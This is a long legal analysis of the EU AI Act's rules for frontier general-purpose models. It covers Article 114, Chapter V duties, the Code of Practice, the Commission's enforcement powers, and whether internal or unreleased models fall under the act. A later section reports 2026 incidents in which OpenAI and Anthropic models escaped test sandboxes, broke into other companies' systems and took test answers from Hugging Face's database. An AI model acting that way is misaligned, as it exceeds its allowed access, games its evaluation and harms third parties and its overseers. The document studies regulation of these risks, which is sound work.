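Civil society organisations such as the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), the European Disability Forum and the Center for Democracy and Technology have criticised the exclusion. They fear that governments will claim national security to use harmful AI for other purposes, such as border control. The member states have no common definition of national security, which makes such claims harder to contest. Vogiatzoglou cites the Pegasus spyware scandal as a warning of how broadly governments invoke national security. While the act was still a draft, ECNL (2022) also pointed out that the treaties seem to distinguish "military" from "defence" matters. An exclusion for all military purposes could therefore cover more than defending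 the country.

The critics' case is stronger when the risk is catastrophic. A system built to carry out cyberattacks for an army could be more dangerous than anything on public sale, yet the AI Act would not require any outside evaluation of it. If the system escaped, it would affect other countries as well as the one that built it.

Governments can argue that Article 4(2) requires them to keep responsibility for national security. Recital 24 adds that international law is the more suitable framework for military AI. Some governments also objected late in the negotiations that the draft would make European companies less competitive, according to *Emerging Technologies and the Laws of War* (Torregrosa Basco, 2026), a report for the European army organisation Finabel. This economic concern may be a sensible reason for an exclusion, but the treaties do not require one for that reason.

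Torregrosa Basco thinks a comprehensive law on military AI would probably need a treaty change, but the EU could already regulate the research, development and market entry of military and dual-use systems. The case law best supports her argument for dual-use products that companies sell across borders. Her argument is weaker for weapons, because of Article 346, and for systems that an army builds for itself, because these may never enter a market.

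A similar dispute concerns the EU Space Act, which the Commission proposed in June 2025 to set common rules for satellites and other space activities. Article 4 preserves the member states' responsibility for national security and "other essential State functions", and sets no criteria for using the exemption. Under a recital, an object used only partly for defence can leave the law's scope while a state operates and controls it for a mission, and each state decides whether this applies. Tretow objects that governments could call a whole project military even if its benefits were mostly civilian. They might also compete for space companies by offering generous exemptions.

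He argues that the treaties do not require such a broad clause. In his view, the sentence on national security in Article 4(2) only confirms a division of powers set out in other articles, and the real limit is Article 346. He would generally exempt only objects used exclusively for military or police purposes. States would have to report and justify their exemptions to the Commission, and wait a set period before returning exempted objects to civilian use.

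The AI Act already has the word "exclusively". It also covers police use of AI, and is stricter on this than Tretow's proposal. But Article 2(3) does not require governments to report when they rely on the exclusion, so the Commission might learn of a doubtful case only from a complaint or a leak. The EU could probably add a duty to report that a company's system is exempt and give a general reason, as long as governments could still withhold secret details under Article 346.

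## The AI Act's rules for the most capable models

The AI Act regulates frontier models mainly through Chapter V (Articles 51 to 56). The chapter sets duties for every provider of a general-purpose model and further duties for providers of models with systemic risk. Legislators added it late to a product safety law, so its connection to the single market is less obvious than the rest of the act's.

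### How the rules entered a product-safety law

The Commission's April 2021 proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models. It sorted AI systems into four risk categories by intended use, and put most duties on systems for sensitive purposes such as hiring staff. EU product law often works this way because a manufacturer can state what a lift or a toy is for, but a model that can translate a contract or write a computer virus has no single purpose.

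The Council and Parliament both tried to fill this gap, but at different points in the supply chain. Article 4b of the Council's text covered general-purpose AI systems that might be put to high-risk uses, and let the Commission adjust the requirements later. Parliament's Article 28b covered foundation models themselves, before anyone had built them into a product, and set the requirements in the law. The Council's Presidency tried to reconcile the two texts in a note of 28 November 2023, and thought the same concerns lay behind both.

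France, Germany and Italy had just called for a third approach, in which developers of foundation models would regulate themselves through codes of conduct and publish "model cards" describing what each model could do, with no penalties at first. The three governments argued that the danger came from particular uses of AI, not from the technology itself. They also worried about burdening European developers such as Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha.

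The Presidency's compromise kept binding duties but let providers show compliance by following codes of practice. It presumed that a model had high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^26 floating-point operations, and that it had a significant impact on the internal market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it.

Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023. They lowered the computing threshold to 10^25 floating-point operations, which brought in more models, and moved the number of business users to an annex of criteria for the Commission to consider. The Presidency's draft would have required every provider of a general-purpose model to evaluate it, but the final act requires this only for models with systemic risk. France, Germany and Italy won a prominent role for codes but not self-regulation, because the Commission can fine a provider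 that breaks the underlying duties whether or not it has signed a code.

### The Council lawyers' opinion on the main aim

In 2022 the Council's Legal Service considered whether the act also needed Article 87 TFEU, on police cooperation, as a legal basis. It concluded that this was "neither justified nor appropriate", according to Statewatch's *Council Legal Service says police cooperation legal basis "is not justified"*. The lawyers found that the act mainly aimed to improve the functioning of the internal market. The act set conditions for selling AI systems, and the police were simply among the users. Any indirect effects on police work were irrelevant to the choice of legal basis.

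This opinion helps defend the act as a whole, but gives much less support to the chapter on frontier models, which was not in the original proposal that the lawyers assessed. One reason for their conclusion was that none of the proposal's stated aims referred to public security, whereas the final act expressly includes harm to public security in its definition of systemic risk. The Legal Service also advises one of the two institutions that adopted the act, and its opinions do not bind the Court.

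### A definition that links catastrophe to the market

Article 3(65), as Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* quotes it, defines systemic risk by four elements:

- The risk is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, which the act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- There is "a significant impact on the Union market".
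- This impact comes either from the models' reach or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- The harm can spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the companies and products that build on the model.

The second element, the impact on the market, is easy to overlook. When Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues summarise the definition in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), they mention the harm to health and security but not the market. On the most natural reading, however, a significant impact on the market is always necessary, and catastrophic harm is one of two ways it can arise. A pandemic started with a model's help would meet this condition because it would close borders and factories. So would a cyberattack that spread through thousands of companies using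 the same model.

The Presidency's draft defined systemic risk as a possible serious impact on "products, capital and services and the society as a whole", and included risks to national security. The final text refers to public security instead, which avoids naming national security, a subject the treaties leave to the member states.

The definition gives the Court a reason in the text to treat the chapter as market law, but it does not satisfy the internal market test by itself. A pandemic damages trade, but not because national laws differ. If any large economic loss were enough, the EU could use Article 114 to regulate earthquake insurance or hospital hygiene, and the principle of conferral would place very little limit on its powers.

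The scale requirement has a clearer function. EU judges interpreting the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, have found that systemic risk differs from other risk in its "scale and impact", according to DSA Observatory's *What makes a risk "systemic"?*. A similar reading of the AI Act would exclude harmful medical advice that a model gave to one user, but include a flaw that reached every hospital using products built on that model.

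### Which models the chapter covers

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if the amount of computation used to train it exceeds a threshold. The Commission can change this threshold by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block.

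Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts. A provider can ask for a reassessment six months after designation. The Commission publishes a list of the models with systemic risk.

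A dangerous model can fall outside these rules if it is not general-purpose. Qureshi and colleagues examined ESM3, a model that designs proteins, and judged that it could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier. Its developer trained ESM3 with about 10^24 operations, above the 10^23 that the Commission uses as an indication of a general-purpose model. But under its guidelines the Commission also looks for the ability to generate language, and ESM3 generates proteins. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3, although one of the act's annexes lists biological sequences among the inputs and outputs to consider when designating a model.

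The guidelines do not bind the Court, which could interpret "general-purpose" more broadly. Parliament and the Council could also amend the category. They would then have to show why the market needs common rules for biological models, as the Commission has tried to do for synthetic DNA.

### The duties in Articles 53 to 55

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for the AI Office, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. The duty to inform other companies has the clearest link to trade. A firm in Lisbon that builds a legal assistant on a French model and sells it in Poland needs to know the model's limits to meet its own obligations. Providers of open-source models don't have to keep the documentation or inform other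 companies unless the model has systemic risk.

Under Article 54, a non-EU provider must appoint a representative in the EU before placing a model on the EU market. The representative checks the documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and responds to the AI Office's requests. If the provider breaks its obligations, the representative must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why. Having a representative to contact does not give the Commission physical control over servers outside the EU.

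Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk:

- **Evaluation.** The provider must test the model using state-of-the-art methods. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model behave dangerously.
- **Assessing and reducing risk.** The provider must look for possible systemic risks at EU level, trace their sources and mitigate them.
- **Incident reporting.** The provider must record serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay".
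- **Cybersecurity.** The provider must adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure, for example against theft of the weights.

The second duty is the broadest and the hardest to justify under Article 114. The Presidency's draft covered risks from placing a model on the market, putting it into service or using it, and the final text adds risks from its "development". This addition makes it easier to argue that the duties begin before release, but it also moves them further from the sale of a product. How it applies to internal deployment and fits with the act's research exemption also depends on other provisions.

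Article 55 requires the provider to mitigate risks but does not set a maximum acceptable level of remaining risk. The act's recitals mention models that lower the barriers to making weapons, copy themselves or escape human control, but they do not specify how unlikely a provider must make such outcomes.

### The Code of Practice and its limits

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in much of this detail. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety and security chapter, a provider of a model with systemic risk writes a safety framework, decides in advance which risks it will accept, tests the model against them and sends the AI Office a report before release. Every signatory must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of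 control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

Signatories to the code include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI, but not Meta (Christoph, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, 2026). Signing is voluntary. Signatories can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, while other providers have to use other adequate means. The Commission has told providers that haven't signed to expect more requests for information.

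A code cannot create a duty that the act does not contain. Parliament and the Council adopted the act under Article 114 TFEU and told the Commission to encourage codes that help apply its Articles 53 and 55. If a code could add to those articles, its drafters would be legislating without a vote in either institution. For the same reason, a code cannot extend the chapter to a protein model like ESM3, even if the code treats biological weapons as a serious risk.

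For example, the code asks signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies its own weights out of the developer's systems, within five days. The act requires only that providers report without undue delay. If Meta reported such a breach after eight days, the Commission could not fine it merely for missing the code's deadline. The same would be true of a signatory, because fines are for breaching the act. The Commission would have to show that eight days was an undue delay, though it could cite the code as evidence of what careful developers do.

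The Digital Omnibus slightly weakened the code's legal status. Article 56(6) originally allowed the Commission to give an approved code "general validity" throughout the EU by an implementing act. The new version, as given in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the Commission only to assess whether codes cover the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and to publish the result. The Commission kept a separate power to adopt common rules if it finds a code inadequate, but those rules too could only implement the duties in the act.

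### What the Commission can do to a provider

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission ask a provider for documents and information. If the information is insufficient, or the Scientific Panel has warned of a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model with the help of independent experts. It can demand access to the model through a programming interface, or to the source code. Article 93 lets it request that the provider take measures, from improving compliance to recalling the model. Article 101 provides for fines.

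Before using these powers, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments to address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle cases by promising to change their conduct.

The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaches its duties, gives misleading information, refuses access to a model or fails to carry out a measure requested under Article 93. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, the maximum would exceed €9 billion.

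Article 93 lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but oddly omits Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. The Commission can request mitigation of those risks only if an evaluation under Article 92 has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". If it merely thinks that a provider has tested a model badly, it can threaten a fine but apparently cannot request better tests under Article 93. The omission may be a drafting mistake, but a company could rely on it.

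### Can the Commission take a model off the market?

In September 2026 the Irish technology lawyer Barry Scannell told the regulatory news service MLex (2026) that the AI Office's strongest power was to impose fines. MLex also reported his view that the office cannot restrict models from the European market. An earlier MLex article, Borak's *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (2026), had reported that it could.

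*Article 93* of the AI Act allows the European Commission to request that providers "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Digital Omnibus amendments in July left that article unchanged.

Scannell's argument would be stronger if it rested on the word "request", because the article does not let the Commission block a model itself. But a provider that does not comply with a request can be punished under Article 101. Recital 164, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, also lists restriction, withdrawal and recall among the ways of making the duties "enforceable". In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the act, says the AI Office can ultimately restrict or recall dangerous models on the EU market.

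Scannell is nevertheless right that the sanction for refusing to withdraw a model is a fine, and the articles on models provide for no daily penalty to make a provider comply. He is also right that restricting a model in Europe might achieve little if it stayed available elsewhere on the internet. The researcher Harshvardhan Pandit pointed out to Soares that a provider could also say it had shut down one model and was using another.

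The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office stronger powers over AI systems that a provider builds on its own model, such as ChatGPT. The office can inspect premises in the EU, prohibit or restrict such a system, and impose daily payments of up to 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover. But these powers enforce the rules on AI systems, few of which apply to an ordinary chatbot. The office could use them if ChatGPT produced prohibited sexual images, but it would be much harder to use them on the grounds that the underlying model could help someone plan a biological attack.

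A recall of a dangerous model would therefore probably go through the following steps:

1. The AI Office asks the provider for its test results, and finds them incomplete or worrying.
2. Independent experts test the model for the Commission and find a serious systemic risk.
3. The AI Office discusses remedies with the provider, which may offer to add safeguards or limit access.
4. If the offer is inadequate, the Commission requests that the provider withdraw the model.
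5. If the provider refuses, the Commission fines it, and the provider can challenge the fine before the EU courts.

The articles set no fixed timetable for most of these steps. The process might suit a model whose dangers emerge gradually, but it would be slow against one that was already attacking computers.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Just before then, the AI Office's model evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to Stan in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The research organisation Pour Demain had recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Digital Omnibus added a requirement that the office receive "adequate resources", without giving a number.

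In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool of choice. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Each was titled "Simple request for information", and providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

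Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission's safety questions covered how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Virkkunen said some providers had received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. A company that does not answer can expect a second request, and a fine if it ignores that one too.

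The Commission's tone hardened in September, after reports that OpenAI's agents had interfered with outside websites. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). On 9 October, the news agency dpa-AFX reported in *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had already volunteered documents that the AI Office found insufficient, according to the Euronews report summarised in Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). The Commission asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

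Incident reporting has been inconsistent. OpenAI reported one of the September incidents, but the Commission has acknowledged that the company did not file a required report about a May 2026 incident in which its models escaped a test and reached the software service RubyGems. It is unclear whether the Commission could fine OpenAI for that omission, because the duty to report already applied in May but the power to impose fines did not. The Commission would have a better case if OpenAI still had not reported the incident after 2 August, when that power took effect.

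These steps show that the Commission is willing to use Article 91. A request for documents also carries the least legal risk of any measure, because it tests neither the limits of Article 55 nor the power to restrict a model.

### Does Article 114 support enforcement from Brussels?

National authorities enforced the EU's tobacco and firearms laws, but the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise providers of general-purpose models. A provider could accept the Act's duties and still argue that Article 114 lets the EU harmonise national laws but not supervise individual companies.

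The United Kingdom twice made a similar argument and lost. In 2004 the EU used the market article to set up ENISA, an agency that advises on network and information security. The United Kingdom objected that giving advice does not harmonise anything, and Advocate General Kokott agreed. The Court nevertheless upheld the agency in 2006, in *United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (C-217/04). It found nothing in the article to suggest that measures must address only member states. It also held that the legislature may create a body to help implement harmonisation if the body's tasks are closely linked to the harmonising laws. ENISA's role has grown since then. According to Cornelißen, in September 2026 it had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both.

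ENISA could only give advice, so its case offers little guidance on orders and fines. The second case (C-270/12) is more relevant. It concerned short selling, in which traders sell borrowed shares and hope to buy them back at a lower price. A 2012 regulation allowed the European Securities and Markets Authority to ban short selling temporarily in an emergency. The United Kingdom argued that Article 114 could not support decisions binding on individual traders. Advocate General Jääskinen agreed that Article 114 was the wrong basis and recommended the reserve power, Article 352.

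The Court upheld the power in 2014. It held that the legislature may let an EU body take such measures where they require technical expertise and a rapid response. The Court also relied on the strict conditions attached to the power. The body could act only if a threat to the markets or the financial system had cross-border effects and national authorities had failed to deal with it adequately.

An older ruling supports recalls more directly. In 1994 the Court rejected Germany's challenge to a product safety directive that let the Commission require member states to act against a particular dangerous product (C-359/92). The Court reasoned that common general rules may not be enough to keep the market united, so harmonisation can include measures about individual products.

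All this supports central enforcement of the AI Act. Evaluating a frontier model takes rare expertise, and 27 authorities could easily disagree about whether its cybersecurity was "adequate". The Court has also long limited the discretion that the EU may delegate to separate agencies, but the AI Office is part of the Commission, which the treaties allow to implement EU law where uniform conditions are needed. A provider could object that Article 93 lets the Commission act wherever a measure is "necessary and appropriate", which is much looser than the emergency conditions for restricting short selling. The Court would probably respond by requiring each withdrawal of a model to be proportionate. Central enforcement would still not make a duty lawful if that duty fell outside Article 114.

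### The chapter under the internal market test

The test begins with existing or likely differences between national laws. The legislature had some evidence of these for AI in general. In 2020 the Commission pointed to a Danish seal for data ethics, voluntary certification in Malta and a German expert commission's call for a five-level system of regulation. Only the German idea was close to a proposal for binding law, and none of the three concerned catastrophic risk.

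A better example is Italy, where the data protection authority ordered OpenAI in 2023 to stop processing Italian users' data, and the company made ChatGPT unavailable in the country for about four weeks. Other member states did not follow. The order showed that a national authority could suddenly close part of the single market to a general-purpose model. But the authority was applying privacy rules that were already common across the EU, not acting on fears about weapons or loss of control.

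A developer facing a fine under Article 55 could use this record to build a serious case that the article is a public security law placed inside a market law. When Parliament and the Council adopted the act, no member state had a law on the catastrophic risks of frontier models. The EU's three largest economies had just opposed binding rules, so they were unlikely to pass their own. Models already circulated freely, so Article 55 removed no obstacle and only added costs. The definition of systemic risk mentions the market, but the duties it triggers concern weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

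The EU's best reply is that Article 55 is part of a common set of rules for a product that companies trade across borders. In the menthol case, the Court looked for differences between national rules on flavoured tobacco as a whole and did not require separate evidence for each flavour. The EU could similarly point to likely differences between national rules on general-purpose models, including rules on transparency and personal data. The developer would answer that all flavours mask the harshness of smoke, whereas the problem of a poor training data summary has little in common with the risk of a dangerous pathogen.

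The EU could also rely on the roaming case, where the Court accepted a forecast of how governments would react to public pressure. ChatGPT had become a mass product within months, and experts were warning publicly about catastrophic risks. If one country had required safety tests before release and another had banned certain models, every company building on those models would have faced different conditions in different countries. France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties at EU level, but some of the 27 national parliaments might still have acted after a serious incident. The EU's forecast is weaker than the one in the roaming case, because governments in that case were already under pressure to lower prices and had an obvious way to do it.

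The case for the chapter is stronger on the next step, whether the law helps to prevent the obstacles, because a provider deals with one set of duties and one enforcer instead of 27. According to the act's first recital, member states also may not restrict AI systems unless the act expressly allows it, but how far this protects models from stricter national rules needs separate analysis.

Article 55 would therefore probably survive a legal challenge as it applies to models on the market, mainly because the Court rarely rejects a legislature's forecast. The duty to deal with risks from development is more vulnerable to one. The EU can defend that duty as a way to make the released model safe, since a developer cannot add every safeguard on the day of release, but this defence fails for a model the developer never intends to release.

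A court is unlikely to settle this soon. The deadline for challenging the original act directly passed long ago. The Digital Omnibus opened a new period for challenges, but only to the provisions it changed and those inseparable from them, and that period ended in mid-October 2026. A company probably cannot challenge a simple request for information, because the request does not oblige it to answer under threat of a fine. A company facing a fine or a request to withdraw a model might offer commitments rather than go to court if it valued its relations with the AI Office.

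## Models that escaped during testing in July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI models had attacked other companies' computer systems during internal tests. The AI Act's duties for frontier developers mostly depend on the developer placing a model on the market, and one of the models involved was one that OpenAI had never meant to release. The incidents therefore raised the question whether the act covers dangerous models that their developers have not yet released or never will.

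### What the companies disclosed

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. To test how well the models could carry out cyberattacks, the company had made them less likely to refuse such tasks and had left off the safeguards it uses for its public products. The models left the isolated test environment, reached the internet and took answers to the test from Hugging Face's database. OpenAI believes the models were only trying to solve the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion.

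*OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available to the public. OpenAI first described the other as a "pre-release" model, but said a week later that it was a research prototype for internal use only, which the company had since deactivated. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's later technical report, which found that an internal-only model, and so the one with the weakest link to any market, had "the broadest confirmed role in the incident".

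"Escape" here means the models acted outside the test environment. OpenAI did not report in July that a copy of either model had left the company's computers.

The day before the Hugging Face announcement, OpenAI said it had paused a different pre-release model that had left its test environment and posted to the software-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. EU officials said in a news report carried by Euronext that both developers had informed the Commission before telling the public. Around the start of September, news emerged that OpenAI's models had also targeted a German website. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) also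 mentions incidents involving Meta's models.

### Whom the act covers

Article 2(1) of the AI Act covers three main groups:

- providers that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, or put AI systems into service in the EU, wherever the provider is based
- deployers, meaning organisations that use an AI system under their own authority, if they are in the EU
- providers and deployers outside the EU, if someone uses the output of their AI system in the EU

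These criteria do not include where a model causes harm, so the act would still have applied to OpenAI's models if they had attacked a Brazilian website instead of the German one.

For general-purpose models, the article mentions only placing on the market. The act defines this as first making the model available on the EU market, which means supplying it there "in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge.

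GPT-5.6 Sol met this definition if customers in the EU could use it. In that case, OpenAI's duties for Sol also applied during its internal tests of the model, because the act's exemption for testing ends when the provider places the model on the market.

The research prototype is much harder to fit within the definition, which requires someone to supply the model in the course of business. MLex raised the possibility that a model could break out of testing and "enter the market on its own", but a developer whose model breaks out has not supplied it, just as a brewery does not supply the beer that thieves take from its warehouse. If the act covered the prototype, that must be because of how OpenAI used it internally.

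### Recital 97 and purely internal processes

The AI Act has no article on internal deployment, a developer's use of its own model inside the company. California's law on frontier AI, by contrast, expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from such use. The closest the EU legislature came to the subject was recital 97, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 97* reproduces. It makes five relevant points:

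- The duties for providers of general-purpose models apply once they have placed the models on the market.
- If a provider builds its own model into its own AI system, and makes that system available on the market or puts it into service, the model counts as placed on the market.
- The duties do not apply when a provider uses its own model for "purely internal processes", provided that these are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect people's rights.
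- Because of the harm they could do, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".
- The definition of a general-purpose model does not cover models that a developer uses only for research, development and prototyping before placing them on the market.

The sentence about systemic risk comes directly after the exception for internal processes and can be read as cancelling it for the most capable models, which would explain the word "always". A developer would reply that the "relevant" obligations are those that apply after a model reaches the market. The order of the sentences favours the first reading. But even if the exception does not apply to a model, the provider has no duties until it has placed that model on the market, because a recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot add to it.

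The exception also has two conditions, and a provider must meet both. A developer that used its model to screen job applicants in Dublin would fail one of them, because the screening would affect the applicants' rights even though no customer depended on the model. A court would more likely look at a model's ordinary use than at what it did during a test, although someone could argue that a model that steals personal data during a test also affects people's rights. If the exception depended on how a test turned out, a developer could not know in advance whether it applied.

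### Pistillo's arguments for covering internal deployment

Seven months before the escapes, Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research, which studies deception and other dangerous behaviour in AI models, analysed the problem in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025). He notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. He is particularly concerned with developers that use their best unreleased models to build even more capable ones.

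He finds four possible arguments in Article 2(1), all of which concern AI systems. The duties on systemic risk fall on providers of models, so the table adds a last column on whether each argument extends to the model inside the system.

| Argument | What brings the developer within the act | Does it trigger the duties on systemic risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Own use | Putting an internal system into service for its own use in the EU | Possibly, through recital 97 |
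| Business use | Making an internal system available for its own business on the EU market | Possibly, through recital 97 or by applying the same reading to models |
| Staff in the EU | Using an internal system in the EU, as a deployer | Not by itself |
| Output in the EU | Running a system abroad and using its results in the EU | Not by itself |

These arguments all depend on some use within the EU, without requiring that the model already be on the EU market. The argument that covers GPT-5.6 Sol is much simpler because it relies on an earlier release.

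The own-use argument has the best support in the act's text. The act defines putting a system into service as supplying it for first use to a deployer "or for own use in the Union". An American developer that gave its engineers in Paris an internal coding assistant would fit this definition fairly well.

The business-use argument goes further, because it treats internal use as placing a model on the market. Pistillo cites the Commission's guide to EU product law, which describes commercial activity as providing goods in a "business related context", and a 2023 regulation that expressly includes goods for use in a trader's own business. He also notes that the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) list a model "used for internal processes" as an example of placing on the market. A court would probably read that example together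 with recital 97 and limit it to processes that customers depend on or that affect people's rights. Pistillo himself doubts that the business-use argument fits the ordinary meaning of "placing on the market". The argument would also leave little difference between that term and "putting into service".

The argument about staff applies if employees in the EU use a system that the company built elsewhere. The argument about output applies if the company runs the system in California to automate research and its staff in the EU use the findings. Either argument could subject the developer to rules on AI systems, but few of those rules apply to an ordinary AI research assistant.

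### The objection that models are not systems

Article 2(1) mentions putting systems into service, but not models. The legislature could easily have included models if it had wanted their internal use to trigger the act. Pistillo rejects this objection, mainly because of what recital 97 says about a company using its own model in its own system. Frontier developers usually connect a model to software tools, data and computers, and together these make an AI system. Pistillo argues that once the developer puts that system into service for its own use in the EU, the model inside it counts as placed on the market.

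He adds that the opposite reading would be strange, because the act would then apply to internal systems built on weaker, specialised models but not to those built on the most capable general-purpose models. He acknowledges that the legislature might have wanted this, since some lawyers regard the duties for general-purpose models as a lighter version of the rules for systems.

The argument is plausible for a developer whose staff in the EU use the system. Its main weakness is that its decisive step depends on a recital that also contains an exception for purely internal processes. For an ordinary research tool, the argument works only if a court decides that the exception does not cover models with systemic risk.

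The act's legal basis, Article 114, is also an argument against a very broad reading. If every use of a model by a developer's own employees counted as "placing on the market", that phrase would lose most of its connection with trade. The broad reading is easier to defend when the internal model supports a service that the developer sells in the EU.

### The exemption for scientific research

Even if internal deployment can bring a model within the act, Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". OpenAI called its prototype a research model, so it could try to rely on this exemption.

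Pistillo reads the exemption as covering only models both developed and used solely for science, which excludes most general-purpose models that a company also uses for other work. Recital 25 also distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which is exempt only until someone puts the resulting system into service or places it on the market.

The act does not define scientific or product-oriented research, so Pistillo looks to REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year, while research to develop a product can extend to full-scale production. He concludes that the scale and purpose of AI research should both matter in classifying it. Training a small, deliberately flawed model to study how deception arises would probably count as scientific. Finding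 a training method that makes the next commercial model more capable would count as product-oriented.

The comparison with chemicals has limits, as he recognises. Some pure science is done on an enormous scale, such as the work at the Large Hadron Collider. Under EU data protection law, scientific research also has a broad meaning that includes technological development and privately funded research. But a court that looked only at purpose would struggle to classify a general discovery about how models learn, because a developer might both publish the discovery and use it in its next product.

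OpenAI's prototype would qualify only if the company had built and used it for science alone. A test of hacking ability can serve science, but a developer can also use the results to decide how to train and sell later models. OpenAI's July announcement does not contain enough information to determine whether the prototype qualifies.

### The exemption for testing before release

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. This exemption is the most obvious defence for a developer whose model escapes during a test.

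Pistillo thinks the exemption ends with the first deployment, even if it is internal. On his reading, a developer may train and test a system without complying with the act, but must comply before using it within the company in the EU. After the escape, OpenAI restricted the prototype "from research access", which suggests researchers had been able to use it before. If some of them worked in the EU, the exemption might already have ended. The act does not specify exactly which activities count as research, testing or development, so a developer could describe many internal uses as further testing.

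The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The act defines this as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data and check that the system complies. The definition is evidently meant for developers that choose to test outside the laboratory, such as a company trying out a medical tool in a hospital, whereas OpenAI had planned a test in isolation. This makes it difficult to argue that a test becomes a real-world test when the model starts attacking real servers.

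Risto Uuk, who leads European policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, takes a broader view. He told MLex that nobody can read the act as leaving a "regulatory black hole" for an experimental agent that has escaped its test environment and is acting on outside systems. The comparison with REACH supports his view. Pistillo suggests that the law can regulate scientific experiments lightly because proper controls limit the harm from an accident, and that reason no longer applies once the controls have failed.

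Uuk's reading would remove the exemption, but the act would apply only if the activity also fell within Article 2(1). GPT-5.6 Sol met that condition if it was on the EU market. The act would still not apply to a prototype that nobody in the EU had ever used.

### When a model's life cycle begins

The Commission's guidelines might seem to offer a way around this problem. According to the text quoted by PPC Land, a model's life cycle begins "at the start of the large pre-training run", the long phase in which the model learns from vast amounts of data. Further development by the same provider is part of the same life cycle and does not create a new model. Under the Code of Practice, signatories should likewise assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the life cycle, including before release.

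This appears to conflict with recital 97, under which the duties apply only once the provider has placed the model on the market. The two are consistent if the start of the life cycle determines how far back the risk assessment must go, and placing the model on the market determines whether the provider has to make one. Similarly, a car maker has to crash-test a new car before selling it, but only if it intends to sell it.

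At least one duty clearly begins before a model is placed on the market, because the two-week period for notifying the Commission about the computing threshold can start during training. A developer with no plans for the EU market could still argue that it is not a "provider", which the act defines as someone who develops a model and places it on the market.

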